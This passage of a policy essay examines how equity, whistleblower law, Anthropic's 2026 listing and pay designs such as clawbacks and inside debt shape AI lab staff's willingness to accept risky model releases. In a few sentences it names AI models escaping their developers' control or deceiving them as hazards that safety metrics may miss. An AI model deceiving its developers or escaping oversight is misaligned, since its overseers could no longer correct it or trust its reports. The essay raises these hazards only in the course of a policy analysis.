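The law gives this protection to "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger even if the lab has broken no law, but the danger must arise from a "catastrophic risk". According to FindLaw, this means a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have helped someone create a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control.

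Other employees have a narrower right to report breaches of the law, including breaches of SB 53 itself. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that a large lab breaches the act if it misleads the public about catastrophic risks or fails to follow its published safety framework. This is an advance, because staff who see managers ignore the company's safety policy can now report it with legal protection.

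The law is weak when a lab follows a bad policy. Suppose a lab's framework permits a release after two weeks of testing, and an engineer on the product team sees evidence that the model could help someone make a biological weapon. The lab has done what it promised, so she has no breach to report, and she may not count as a covered employee. A colleague on the safety team could report the same evidence. The law's wording doesn't make clear how many employees it covers, and the institute expects courts may have to decide.

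The threshold also excludes many serious harms. A series of small frauds would not count, because the damage would not come from a single incident. A cyberattack that a person directs a model to carry out would not count either, however much damage it caused, because the model would not be acting without human oversight. The institute notes that a danger to 49 people would not qualify, and worries that employees will stay silent because they can't calculate how much harm an uncertain risk might cause.

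The whistleblower protections in California's AI safety law also exclude contractors, although labs often use them for safety testing. Early drafts covered contractors, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

Once an employee who qualifies shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the lab must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. She can also ask the court for a temporary order while the case continues. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, less than 0.3% of the $3.75 million that the researcher in the earlier example stood to forfeit, so a lawsuit for damages is a much greater deterrent.

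OpenAI disputes Tomek Korbak's account of his dismissal from the company, which centres on his communications with METR, a private evaluator. Even if Korbak is right, SB 53 may not have protected those communications, because METR is not one of the recipients the law lists.

SB 53 also requires large developers to give covered employees an anonymous internal channel. The lab must send monthly updates to the person who made a report and share reports with its directors every quarter, except with any director or officer the report accuses. This could get a warning to the board when managers would prefer to withhold it. An employee can use the channel if she acts in good faith, but she is protected against retaliation only if she has reasonable cause for her belief. SB 53 might therefore not protect a sincere employee with weak evidence if her managers worked out who she was.

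### Europe's rules and the proposed federal law

The European Union's Whistleblowing Directive protects employees, contractors, job applicants and former workers who report breaches of EU law, according to Koivula and Koch. They can report to their employer or a national authority, and in some urgent cases go public. Since 2 August 2026, the directive has explicitly covered breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence.

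On the same date, the European Commission's AI Office gained powers to investigate providers of general-purpose models and enforce the rules against them. It prefers to start by holding technical discussions with the company, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* lets people who work with these providers anonymously send documents and answer follow-up questions.

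As in California, the law is hard to use when a danger breaks no rule. The AI Act sets broad duties for the makers of powerful models, so a researcher may find one that fits her concern, but she has to identify a breach and not just a bad decision. The directive also takes effect through member states' national laws, and most frontier lab staff work in California or London. They could probably send the AI Office a report, but they might struggle to use a member state's employment law against an employer in San Francisco.

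The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a Senate bill before the US Congress, would fill much of this gap. It would protect anyone who reports a failure to respond appropriately to "a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The protection would apply even if the lab had broken no law, and the bill sets no minimum number of deaths. It covers contractors and former employees, and no employment contract could waive its protections. Someone who won their case would get their job back at the same seniority, along with double back pay and compensation for their losses.

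The bill would also forbid retaliation in the terms of "post-employment", which might stop a lab from excluding a whistleblower from a tender offer. But it has no provision specific to equity. For someone paid mostly in shares, the bill's protection would depend heavily on whether a court counted lost vesting as back pay.

Republican senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill with support from both parties on 15 May 2025. It went to the Senate's labour committee and was still there in June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. Unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

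The federal bill protects reports to regulators, law enforcement, Congress and managers, but not to the press. Coxon's public posts, which neither SB 53 nor the federal bill would have protected, reached far more people than a letter to an attorney general would have. Caution about protecting public warnings is reasonable, because they can reveal dangerous techniques. But an official who receives a confidential report may lack the expertise to judge it or the power to act on it. The Institute for Law & AI notes that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a lab has broken no law.

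Whistleblower laws also do little for someone who resigns voluntarily. If managers ignore a researcher's report and she leaves in protest, the lab can normally cancel her unvested shares under the ordinary terms of the grant without retaliating against her. She would lose the same $3.75 million as a colleague who left for unrelated reasons. If she stays and keeps reporting the problem, her shares continue to vest, and the lab takes a legal risk if it dismisses her.

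## What changes when staff can sell their shares

An employee who has sold her vested shares keeps the money whatever she later says about her employer. Until she can sell, most of her wealth depends on a company she may want to criticise. Share sales could therefore make lab staff more independent. But if the company is listed on a stock market, staff can see every day what their remaining shares are worth, which could make them care more about the next few months' results.

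### Being able to afford to leave

The researcher in the earlier example objects to a decision by her lab, but she would give up $5.8 million by leaving for a job at a regulator. If she has $1 million in savings, that is several times everything she owns, and too much to lose over her objection. If she has already sold $20 million of shares, she can afford to leave over the same objection, because she would never need to work again.

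Selling shares can also make staff more or less willing to accept a risky release. The employee with $10 million in shares, who would pay another $10 million to avoid having helped cause a disaster, gained from release if the chance of disaster was below 7.5%. If she sells $4.5 million of her shares, she gains only if that chance is below 5.3%, because she now loses less by waiting.

A colleague who cares only about money may become less careful after selling shares. With $10 million in shares and $1 million elsewhere, she would oppose any release with more than about a 6% chance of ruining the company, because it would ruin her too. After moving $4.5 million into safer investments, she would accept a risk of up to about 11%. Share sales therefore probably encourage caution among people who already worry about harm to others, and reduce it among people who were careful mainly to protect their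 savings.

### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026, after selling shares to investors at $83 each. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports from the company's filings that employees held $232 billion at that price, most of it from around 1.8 billion stock options with an average exercise price of $2.91 and the rest from 1.1 billion other awards. An outside estimate that Cameron cites puts up to 2,800 employees above $10 million and 600 above $100 million. The totals probably include unvested awards, so many people own less than these figures suggest.

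Options this cheap to exercise behave almost like shares, as with the $1 options in the earlier example, so they should do little to make Anthropic's longer-serving staff more willing to take risks. Newer staff may hold options with much higher exercise prices.

Fore (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee* that staff could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day and can sell another 35% after Anthropic publishes its results for 2026. According to MarketWatch, they can do so from the second full trading day after the results, when the lock-up ends for 1.7 billion shares held by staff and others. More shares are released over the next year, roughly every two weeks after each earnings report. The lock-up also ends for about 1.3 billion shares on four dates between 15 December and 2 February, but most of these probably belong to other shareholders, given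 the limits on staff sales.

Former employees could also sell on the first day, so the lock-up, unlike vesting, gives employees no reason to stay. Under the published terms, someone who resigned in protest the day after the listing would lose only her unvested awards.

Anthropic's seven founders each sold about $280 million of shares in the offering. The company disclosed the planned sale two days before trading began, in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), so the founders weren't reacting to the later fall in the share price. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Founders Are Cashing Out While the Stock Tanks*, presents the sale as a bad sign because the price fell below $83 within a week. Each founder sold about 1.4% of their holdings and kept shares worth roughly $19.9 billion at the offer price, so their financial interest in Anthropic's growth hardly changed.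 According to Tangermann, they can sell up to 29% of their holdings after the company reports its results for the first quarter of 2027.

### Sales that the company controls

OpenAI was still unlisted when Anthropic went public, so OpenAI's staff have depended on tender offers to sell their shares. The table compares OpenAI's two most recent large offers with Anthropic's tender offer of February 2026 and the first day of Anthropic's listing. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Opens $5–6Bn Employee Share Sale at $350Bn Valuation* describes the February offer.

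| Sale | Size | Main conditions for sellers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2024 | About $1.5 billion or $1.6 billion (reports differ) | Units granted more than two years earlier; lower guaranteed limit for former staff |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | $6.6 billion sold, of $10.3 billion allowed | At least two years at the company; up to $30 million each |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | $5 billion to $6 billion planned | Current and former staff with at least a year's service |
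| Anthropic, 19 November 2026 | Up to 315 million shares, worth $26 billion at the offer price | Current and former staff, officers and non-founder directors; 10% of holdings |

Anthropic's current and former staff could sell about four times as much in one day as OpenAI's sold in the entire October 2025 offer, and they didn't need managers to arrange a buyer. Andrew Ho, who left OpenAI after eight months, would not have met the two-year condition of the company's 2025 sale.

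OpenAI's 2025 sale also shows that people don't always sell as soon as they can. CNBC reported that the company had allowed sales of up to $10.3 billion, so eligible holders left more than a third of that unused. The $30 million limit may have stopped the richest holders from selling more. Others presumably expected the price to rise. The sale valued OpenAI at $500 billion, and investors valued it at $852 billion the following spring. Staff who expect gains like that may remain heavily invested in their employer even when they could afford to be independent of it.

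### Will people leave Anthropic?

On the day of the listing, Palazzolo's *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* raised the possibility that newly rich staff would resign. By early December there was no public count of how many had left or how many had sold shares. Trading volume on the first day was 857 million shares, but MarketWatch points out that this figure doesn't show who was selling.

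Better evidence comes from earlier listings. The economist Shai Bernstein, in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015), studied American companies that applied to list between 1985 and 2003. Companies that complete a listing may differ from those that give up, so a plain comparison would mislead. Bernstein instead used changes in the NASDAQ index during the two months after a company applied. A fall in the index makes the company more likely to withdraw but should have little to do with the quality of its research several years later.

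Inventors at companies that went public were about 18% more likely to leave. The companies produced roughly as many patents as before, but the quality of those patents, measured by how often later ones cited them, fell by about 40%, partly because the inventors who stayed did less influential work. The companies made up for some of this by hiring new inventors and buying other firms' technology.

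If Anthropic follows the same pattern, it will lose some experienced researchers and replace them with people who joined a large public company. This could reduce internal criticism even if nobody leaves over safety, because newcomers have seen fewer of the lab's past decisions. Research that takes years to pay off, including some safety research, may also suffer. But Bernstein measured patents, not safety, and most of the companies in the study were far smaller than Anthropic. Anthropic's staff could also sell shares in February, so some who wanted to cash out and leave may already have done so.

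Bernstein found a weaker effect where the chief executive also chaired the board, which suggests that managers cut back on ambitious research when they fear for their jobs. Anthropic's founders have less reason for that fear because they hold 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, though the trust elects most of the directors.

The share price will influence departures too. Aldatmaz and colleagues found that unvested equity kept people from leaving only where the stock had done well. Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on 19 November and at $88.30 the next day, then fell below the offer price. Someone who joined years ago still has a lot of money to lose by leaving early, but a recruit whose options have an exercise price near $83 might lose very little. Shares in Cerebras, an AI chip company that listed about six months before Anthropic, also fell sharply, according to The Information's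 *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees*. Five analysts who recommended Anthropic's stock were more hopeful, with an average target price of about $116, according to Dina (2026) in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*.

Anthropic had prepared for the problem of staff who care mostly about money. *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) reports that before the listing, the company asked job candidates what they would do if the stock fell to zero. The question may put off a few people, but a candidate who wants the shares can easily guess what answer Anthropic wants.

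Three former employees and two other people familiar with Anthropic said it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew (Nolan, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*). Anthropic replied that it remained true to its vision of putting safety and people at the centre. The reported difficulty predates the listing, so later departures won't by themselves show that the listing caused people to leave.

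### A price every day and results every quarter

Staff at an unlisted lab learn what their shares are worth once or twice a year, but Anthropic's staff can now check at any moment. They hold about 2.9 billion options and other awards, so each $1 fall in the share price costs them $2.9 billion on paper. When the price fell from $97.17 to $88.30 in one day, they lost about $26 billion on paper, or almost $5 million per employee on average.

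Selling dates make short-term price movements matter more. Suppose a researcher has $10 million in vested Anthropic shares and plans to sell $3.5 million of them after the annual results. A safety team asks for three more months of work on a model the company was about to release, and the delay disappoints investors. The share price falls by 15% and stays down until the model comes out in the spring. If the researcher sold as planned, she would get $525,000 less. She could wait for the price to recover, but she can't be sure that it will. An employee who couldn't sell until the following year would lose nothing from the delay.

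Managers of listed companies face similar pressure from analysts' quarterly earnings forecasts, because a company's share price is likely to fall if it misses them. Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel tested whether managers put workers at risk to avoid this in *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (2017). They matched injury records that American workplaces had reported to the federal safety regulator with their parent companies' earnings. Injury and illness rates were roughly 5% to 15% higher in years when a company met or just beat the forecast than in years when it missed it or beat it comfortably.

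When a company barely reaches a target, its managers have often strained to get there. Caskey and Ozel's evidence suggests that they did this partly by giving employees more work and spending less on safety. The study can't rule out every other explanation, since companies that barely reach their targets may have had unusually busy years. But the link was weaker where unions were stronger and where injuries raised the company's insurance premiums more. Both findings are consistent with managers cutting safety when doing so costs the company little and nobody is in a position to object.

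At an AI lab, the equivalent might be shortening a model's testing so that its revenue arrives before the quarter ends, or moving computing power from safety research to paying customers. The temptation may be greater at a lab than at a factory, because injured workers know they have been hurt and can claim compensation, while a skipped test leaves no such trace. But investors have valued AI companies mostly for growth, and a lab that is spending heavily may worry less about a few cents of earnings than a manufacturer would.

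Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter of 2026 to 47% in the third, and Dina reported that growth was the main question for some investors. By early December the company had no record of meeting or missing forecasts as a listed company, so any effect of this scrutiny on its safety decisions remains a prediction. Mowshowitz saw signs of adjustment even in the first draft of the prospectus, which he thought played down both the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. The prospectus did warn investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", which gave them notice that a delay was possible.

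### Gifts to outside safety groups

Staff can also influence safety by giving their money away. Many of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety field or from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how donations can do the most good and considers AI one of humanity's most neglected risks. If staff gave 1% of their $232 billion to research groups, independent evaluators and campaigners, that would be $2.3 billion. The recipients could then offer better salaries to people who leave the labs, which would make it easier for researchers to resign without joining a competitor.

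Anthropic encourages such gifts by matching employees' donations of equity with its own non-voting shares, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, so nobody yet knows how much they will give or to whom. *Here's What Anthropic Employees Plan To Do With Their Wealth* (Kanchwala, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that many were thinking first of family homes and help for relatives, while some were considering donations worth millions. Global health and animal welfare charities also hope for a share. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price, but the pledges are not reserved for AI safety.

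A safety group that accepts this money may come to depend on the company it is supposed to watch. Suppose a group spends $10 million a year, of which $4 million comes from Anthropic employees who each give a fixed share of their wealth. If Anthropic's share price halves, the group loses $2 million. Its director therefore has a reason to hesitate before publishing a report that could cause such a fall or backing a law that would slow the company down. She may also worry about offending donors who still work there, even if none has asked her to keep quiet.

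The field has already lost a funder because one fortune disappeared. The FTX Future Fund had promised money to AI safety projects, among other causes, before the cryptocurrency exchange behind it collapsed in November 2022. The fund's staff resigned, and many people never received the grants it had promised them.

A group can reduce the danger by selling donated shares as soon as the lock-up allows and keeping several years' spending in reserve. This protects the money it already has, but next year's donations will still depend on the share price. To fix that, the group would need a wider range of donors, including people with no stake in any AI lab.

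So far, Anthropic's critics have kept speaking out despite the prospect of donations. More than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day it listed, and Jacob Coxon was among the speakers. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who co-founded a group that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies, told Nolan that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". But most of the money has yet to arrive, and a better test will come when groups that have received large gifts from Anthropic's staff have to decide whether to criticise one of its releases.

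## Pay designs that weaken the reward for speed

An employee who sells her shares depends less on her lab's share price, but the lab's next grant ties her to it again. In the earlier example, someone with $10 million in shares made money on average from an immediate release whenever the chance of a ruinous disaster was below 15%, because waiting would have cost her 15% of her shares' value. A lab could lower this threshold by changing how it pays her. AI labs have tried few of the possible pay designs, so most of the evidence comes from banks and from dangerous industries such as oil. Bank regulators have imposed several of these designs since the 2007–08 financial crisis.

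### Cash for the people who judge risk

Adam Scholl proposed the simplest change in *Pay risk evaluators in cash not equity*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong. The people who decide whether a new model is safe to release usually hold shares in the lab, and those shares would probably lose value if the lab stopped releasing models. Scholl called this an extreme conflict of interest and argued that labs should pay these people in cash.

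An evaluator with a fixed salary and no shares gains nothing from an early release. If she cares at all about harm to strangers, she will prefer to wait whenever waiting removes some danger. This could make her too cautious, since she loses nothing from a delay. She could also still lose her salary if her managers dislike bad news.

No frontier lab is known to pay its safety testers this way. Anthropic's "financially disinterested" trustees come closest, but they don't test models. Other fields apply the principle to people who examine the evidence. American rules forbid auditors from owning shares in the companies they audit. In 2009 the Financial Stability Forum, a group of national regulators, recommended that banks pay their risk-control staff independently of the businesses they oversee.

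Readers of Scholl's post argued about the cost of replacing equity with cash. One estimated that large labs paid mid-level engineers and researchers $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in equity, and that replacing the equity of 1,000 people would cost roughly $600 million a year. Another replied that only a small fraction of staff work on evaluations. At the same rates, replacing the equity of 50 evaluators would cost less than $30 million a year, which a leading lab could easily afford.

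Recruitment is a harder problem, because staff expect their shares to grow. If an evaluator takes $600,000 in cash and her colleague takes $600,000 in shares that rise fivefold, the colleague ends up with $3 million. The European Union and Britain capped bankers' bonuses in 2014 as a proportion of fixed pay, and banks responded by raising fixed pay. *Does the bonus cap work?* (Harris, Sakalauskaite and Tanaka, 2023) cites research which found that European banks still kept their best executives. People may therefore accept a different form of pay if the total stays the same. But bank shares seldom rise fivefold in two years, so a lab would have to match the value evaluators expect their shares to reach, which is higher than their value on the day of the grant.

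Cash might also attract more sceptical people. In the earlier example, the more worried applicant valued $1.5 million in shares at $1.05 million, and the more hopeful one valued them at about $1.43 million. If the lab offered $1.2 million in cash instead, the worried applicant would like the job better and the hopeful one would like it less. That seems good for hiring evaluators, whose work calls for suspicion, although other staff might then dismiss them as pessimists.

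One objection to paying evaluators in cash concerns their status among colleagues. A commenter argued that a warning carries more weight when the person giving it also stands to lose money, and that colleagues may feel more loyalty to evaluators who are ordinary employees and so respect a decision that costs everyone a great deal. Another reader replied that a lab should act on an estimate of risk however loyal the evaluator seems, and that a system in which loyalty matters is already broken. The first commenter agreed but did not expect labs to have a working system soon, and still favoured cash on balance.

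OpenAI's experience in 2023 gives the objection some support. The outside directors who dismissed Altman held no equity, and they failed to win over employees who did. Paying evaluators in cash can remove a bias from their judgement, but the people who have to accept that judgement still own shares.

Deciding who counts as an evaluator is also hard. A lab's leaders have the most influence over a release and usually own the most stock, so a scheme that covered only testers would miss the largest conflict of interest. A researcher who moved from building models to testing them would have to change how she was paid, which might discourage useful moves. If she already had $40 million in vested shares, a cash salary would barely change her interests unless the lab also required her to sell the shares. Another reader would have felt safer if no technical or policy staff held equity, but thought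 this might be too expensive.

### Deferral and clawback

Before the financial crisis, a banker could collect a large bonus when a risky bet succeeded and pay nothing back when it failed. Harris and her co-authors explain how British rules tried to correct this. Banks must defer part of the bonus of anyone whose decisions could endanger the firm. If those decisions turn out badly, the bank can cancel the deferred part, which is called malus, or claw back what it has already paid.

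Clawbacks could keep an AI researcher's money at risk after she has sold her shares. Suppose the employee with $10 million in shares sells half of them. Only her remaining $5 million depends on the release, and her threshold is still 15%. If the lab could reclaim the $5 million in cash after a disaster, a failed release would cost her $10 million. Waiting would still cost her 15% of her remaining shares, or $750,000, so her threshold would fall to 7.5%. The lab would pay nothing extra unless staff demanded compensation for the risk, but it might struggle to recover money that an employee had already spent or given away.

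The best evidence that such rules change behaviour comes from laboratory experiments. *How do bonus cap and malus affect risk and effort choice* (Harris, Mercieca and colleagues, 2018) found that people took more risk when a bonus rose with their gains and carried no penalty for losses, and that malus reduced the effect. In a later experiment, Harris, Tanaka and Soane had 253 participants invest on behalf of an imaginary bank. Malus again reduced risk-taking when the bonus depended on a participant's own results, but was much less effective when participants earned the bonus by beating their peers.

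The second result is discouraging for AI labs, where the value of equity depends heavily on staying ahead of rivals. But participants in the same experiment took less risk when their bonus depended on their whole team avoiding a loss. A lab could attach a similar condition to the pay of everyone who works on a release. Colleagues would then have a reason to check one another's work, but also a reason to resent whoever reported a failure afterwards.

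Employers can cancel the effect of a clawback by making the rest of an employee's pay rise faster with the share price. In a theoretical model by Harris, Sakalauskaite and Tanaka, banks restore the incentive to take risks by offering bonuses that grow faster than the share price. An AI lab could do the same with stock options. In the earlier options example, waiting cost the employee 37.5% of a $10 million stake. If the lab could also claw back $10 million of her earlier pay, she would still gain from release at any chance of disaster below about 19%, a higher threshold than with ordinary shares and no clawback.

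Deferral may also cost employers money. A study of six large British banks, summarised on the Bank of England staff blog Bank Underground, found some evidence that the deferral rules raised total pay. This is plausible, since people usually want compensation for waiting and for the risk of never being paid.

Britain loosened its rules on deferring bankers' bonuses in October 2025. Some senior managers had waited seven years for the last of their deferred bonus, or effectively eight, counting the time they then had to hold the shares, according to ISS's *October 2025 UK Bankers’ Remuneration Rules Update* (2025). The minimum deferral period is now four years for everyone covered. The compulsory deferral on a £1 million bonus also fell from £600,000 to £468,000, because the 60% rate now applies only to the part above £660,000 and a 40% rate applies to the rest.

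The Prudential Regulation Authority's policy statement *PS21/25* (2025), which set out the change, justified the four-year minimum period with an internal analysis of how long bad decisions take to come to light. Banks had discovered fewer than half of the harmful outcomes within three years and 70% within four, which leaves 30% to emerge after the minimum period ends. The regulator argued that other rules reduce this risk, such as longer clawback periods and the power to cut pay unrelated to the original decision.

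Nobody has comparable figures for AI. The victim of a break-in may notice it within days, but someone who learned a dangerous technique from a model might not use it for years. A lab would have to guess how long to keep pay at risk, and a long period would make hiring harder. The British regulators shortened their period partly to help banks compete with foreign banks for staff. A lab that was alone in adopting long clawbacks would face the same pressure, and no regulator would hold its rivals to even a four-year minimum.

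### Who would declare a safety failure

A bank's losses eventually appear in its accounts, but at an AI lab, people may disagree about whether a failure has happened. If a criminal uses a model to write more convincing scam emails, the lab can blame the criminal, and the testers can say they followed their managers' procedure.

British banks decide such questions themselves, but the Prudential Regulation Authority supervises the process. It expects a bank to stop an employee's awards from vesting during an investigation until the bank has reached a decision. AI labs have no such supervisor. Nolan (2026) observes in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that, for now, labs alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. If a lab also decided when a clawback applied, the managers who approved a release could be judging whether it had failed when their own pay depended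 on the answer.

Companies could also use clawbacks against critics. If its contracts had allowed clawback for "safety misconduct", OpenAI could have demanded back past pay from the three safety researchers it dismissed in October 2026, who deny misconduct. Any such clause would need a narrow definition of misconduct and a right of appeal to someone outside the company.

An outside panel would be more credible, especially if the lab could not dismiss its members or cut their fees. It would also need access to internal records and the right to publish its reasons, which a lab might resist, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's report suggest. The panel might need less access if the contract named a measurable harm, such as the casualty and damage thresholds in California's SB 53. Such a standard would leave less to argue about, but it would probably have excluded the break-in at Hugging Face.

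Even a fair panel depends on employees to report what happened, and a penalty for failure gives them a reason to stay silent. Suppose an employee with $5 million at risk of clawback discovers, after a release, that the model has caused serious harm. She thinks there is a 40% chance that somebody else will find out. Reporting would cost her $5 million, while silence would cost her $2 million on average. If the contract reduced the penalty to $1 million for anyone who reported promptly, she would be better off reporting whenever the chance of discovery was above 20%. A lab that wants honest reports therefore has to penalize concealment much more heavily than failure that is promptly reported.

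### Debt-like pay

Debt-like pay, which economists call inside debt, aims at the same effect from the start of a contract. *Inside debt and bank risk* (2016) describes its usual forms, company pensions and deferred salary. The company sets no assets aside for them, so if it fails, executives must claim alongside its other unsecured creditors.

Suppose the lab gives the employee in the original example a fixed claim of $10 million, payable in several years' time, which she loses only if the release goes wrong. If she supports release, she has a chance of 1 − *p* of keeping both her $10 million in shares and her $10 million claim. If the lab waits, she has $8.5 million in shares and the whole claim:

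*(1 − p) × $20 million = $18.5 million*

The two sides are equal when *p* is 7.5%, half the original threshold. The claim has the same effect as a conscience worth $10 million to her, but it also works on someone who doesn't care about strangers. More generally:

*break-even p = 15% × shares ÷ (shares + fixed claim)*

Growth weakens the effect. If her shares rise fivefold to $50 million and the claim stays at $10 million, the threshold climbs back to 12.5%. The lab would have to raise the claim to $50 million to restore the original balance. Alces's *The false promise of risk-reducing incentive pay* criticises debt-like pay partly as an inefficient way to adjust incentives when a firm changes, and few firms change as quickly as AI labs.

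The contract must also cancel the claim if the named harm occurs, even if the company survives. An ordinary pension disappears only if the company fails, and a lab can survive a disaster that kills other people. Suppose a disaster would halve the share price but leave the lab in business. An employee who holds only shares gains from release at any risk of disaster below 30%. Adding an ordinary pension doesn't change that threshold, because the lab would still pay the pension after the disaster. If the disaster cancels her claim, the threshold falls to 10%.

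Edmans and Liu's *Inside Debt* (2011) made the theoretical case for paying managers partly in company debt. Shareholders gain without limit when a gamble succeeds and leave creditors with much of the loss when it fails, so a manager who holds only shares may gamble too much. Edmans and Liu showed that debt restrains her better than a bonus paid only if the company stays solvent, because debt still pays something in bankruptcy, and pays more if she has preserved more of the company's value, while the bonus pays nothing.

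The all-or-nothing claim in the example is closer to the inferior bonus. Once the harm happens, the employee loses her $10 million and has no further financial reason to limit the damage. A graded claim would be better. If she lost $1 million for every $100 million of harm to outsiders, up to the full $10 million, she would still gain by quickly shutting down a dangerous model. Edmans and Liu also found that managers should usually hold proportionally more equity than debt, because equity encourages effort. A lab that followed their advice would reduce the reward for speed without removing it.

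Many executives already hold a good deal of inside debt, which is debt in their own firms. In a summary that Small (2010) posted on Harvard Law School's corporate governance forum, Edmans and Liu noted that American companies had to disclose this debt from 2007, and that some chief executives turned out to hold more of it than equity. The insurer AIG, which the US government had rescued in 2008, announced that it would tie 80% of executives' bonuses to the price of its bonds and 20% to the price of its shares. Edmans welcomed the plan as a way to prevent future crises.

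*Inside Debt, Bank Default Risk, and Performance during the Crisis* (Bennett, Güntay and Unal, 2010) uses pay data from the end of 2006 for the chief executives of 371 American banks and bank holding companies. Over the next two years, the average estimated chance of default within a year rose from 0.13% to 3.21%. Banks whose chief executives held more debt relative to equity at the end of 2006 had a lower risk of default at the end of 2008 and performed better during the financial crisis.

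Cautious banks may choose cautious chief executives and pay them in pensions. Bennett and colleagues found that banks with more inside debt already had better ratings from their supervisors before the crisis, which fits that explanation. They tried to isolate the effect of pay by using differences in chief executives' ages and in state income tax, which affect how much pay people want to defer. The link remained, but older executives may be more careful for other reasons, so the causal evidence is suggestive at best.

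*Bank CEO incentives and the credit crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2010) found some evidence that banks did worse when their chief executives' interests were closer to those of shareholders, and no evidence that they did better. Banks that paid more in options or cash bonuses did no worse than others. The chief executives also kept most of their shares and lost heavily, so they presumably did not see the crisis coming. Better pay contracts can't correct a mistaken belief that everyone shares. If a lab's staff all think a model is safe, a $10 million claim will make them check more carefully, but it won't help them know what to look for.

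Deferred pay can also fail to discourage risk-taking if employees can withdraw it early. *Inside Debt and the Design of Corporate Debt Contracts* reports that lenders charged less interest when executives could withdraw their deferred pay only after the company expected to have repaid its loans, evidently because lenders trusted those executives more. At an AI lab, an employee's deferred pay would have to stay locked up until the danger from the model she approved had passed, even if she had left for a rival. But the people most at risk from the model are not lenders and cannot demand such terms.

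### Caps on returns

A cap weakens the reward for speed by limiting what anyone can gain from success. If the employee's shares could pay her at most $9 million, waiting would cost her only $500,000, and her threshold would fall from 15% to about 5.6%. With a cap of $8.5 million, she would lose nothing by waiting. A cap of $100 million would make no difference, because her shares are worth far less.

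When OpenAI created its profit-making subsidiary in 2019, it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in. A cap that high would have constrained investors only after enormous success, long after the company had made many of its decisions about how fast to develop the technology.

OpenAI removed the cap in its 2025 restructuring, when doing so would have been worth most to shareholders. Altman had argued that the cap made sense when one company might dominate advanced AI, but not when there were several strong competitors. SoftBank had also made part of its investment conditional on a restructuring. A cap lasts only while the lab can raise money and hire without removing it, and both are harder when rivals offer uncapped gains.

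Limits on equity may also reduce effort. Edmans warned in City AM that executives whose share ownership is capped have less reason to work productively. A lab might accept some loss of effort in return for caution, but effort on safety could fall too. One reader of Scholl's post suggested "windfall equity" instead, which would pay out only if AI safely made the world much better. This would reward the outcome people want, but someone would have to decide when it had been achieved, and staff who could not wait that long might place little value on the shares.

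### Bonuses for safety

A lab could also pay staff directly for good safety results. A $1 million bonus that the employee loses if the release goes wrong works like a small fixed claim and lowers her threshold only from 15% to 13.6%. To have much effect compared with her shares, the bonus would have to be far larger than companies usually offer for safety.

Companies are willing to attach unusual conditions to pay. *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* (Gerut, 2026) describes share awards at SpaceX that depend on Elon Musk reaching market-value targets and, in one case, founding a human colony on Mars. The latest share awards to Dario and Daniela Amodei at Anthropic pay out in quarterly instalments for as long as they stay. Microsoft has come closer to a safety bonus. After serious intrusions by foreign hackers, it announced in 2024 that a third of the individual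 performance part of its top executives' bonuses would depend on their work on cybersecurity.

The oil industry shows how such schemes go wrong. In 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people. An independent panel led by former US secretary of state James Baker concluded that BP had mistaken its improving rate of personal injuries for evidence that its industrial processes were safe. Falls and cuts are common enough to count every month, while a major explosion may not happen for decades, so a company can improve its injury rate without reducing the risk of an explosion.

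Transocean owned the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, where 11 workers died in 2010. The company still told shareholders that it had achieved its best year for safety, because its bonus formula used the frequency and potential severity of incidents across its whole fleet. After public criticism, executives donated their safety bonuses to a fund for the victims' families.

An AI lab could make the same mistake by rewarding staff for reducing the number of harmful answers its models give. That number is easy to measure but may have little to do with whether a model would deceive its developers or escape their control.

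Bonuses for low accident counts can also discourage people from reporting accidents. The US Government Accountability Office looked for evidence of this in 2012 and found very little research. Two studies had tested for an effect on reporting and found none, but experts told the office that workers might hide injuries when the whole group would lose a reward. The risk is probably greater at an AI lab, because a tester can describe a disturbing result as a fault in the test more easily than a worker can hide a broken arm.

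Labs could pay testers for the problems they find, as software companies already pay outsiders who report security flaws. This would reverse the incentive by encouraging testers to look harder before a release, but they might also submit many trivial problems, or save a serious one for the period when it would earn the most. A board could judge the quality of safety work instead of using a count, as Microsoft's does with cybersecurity, but the bonus would then depend on directors who may want the release themselves.

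### Promises to give the money away

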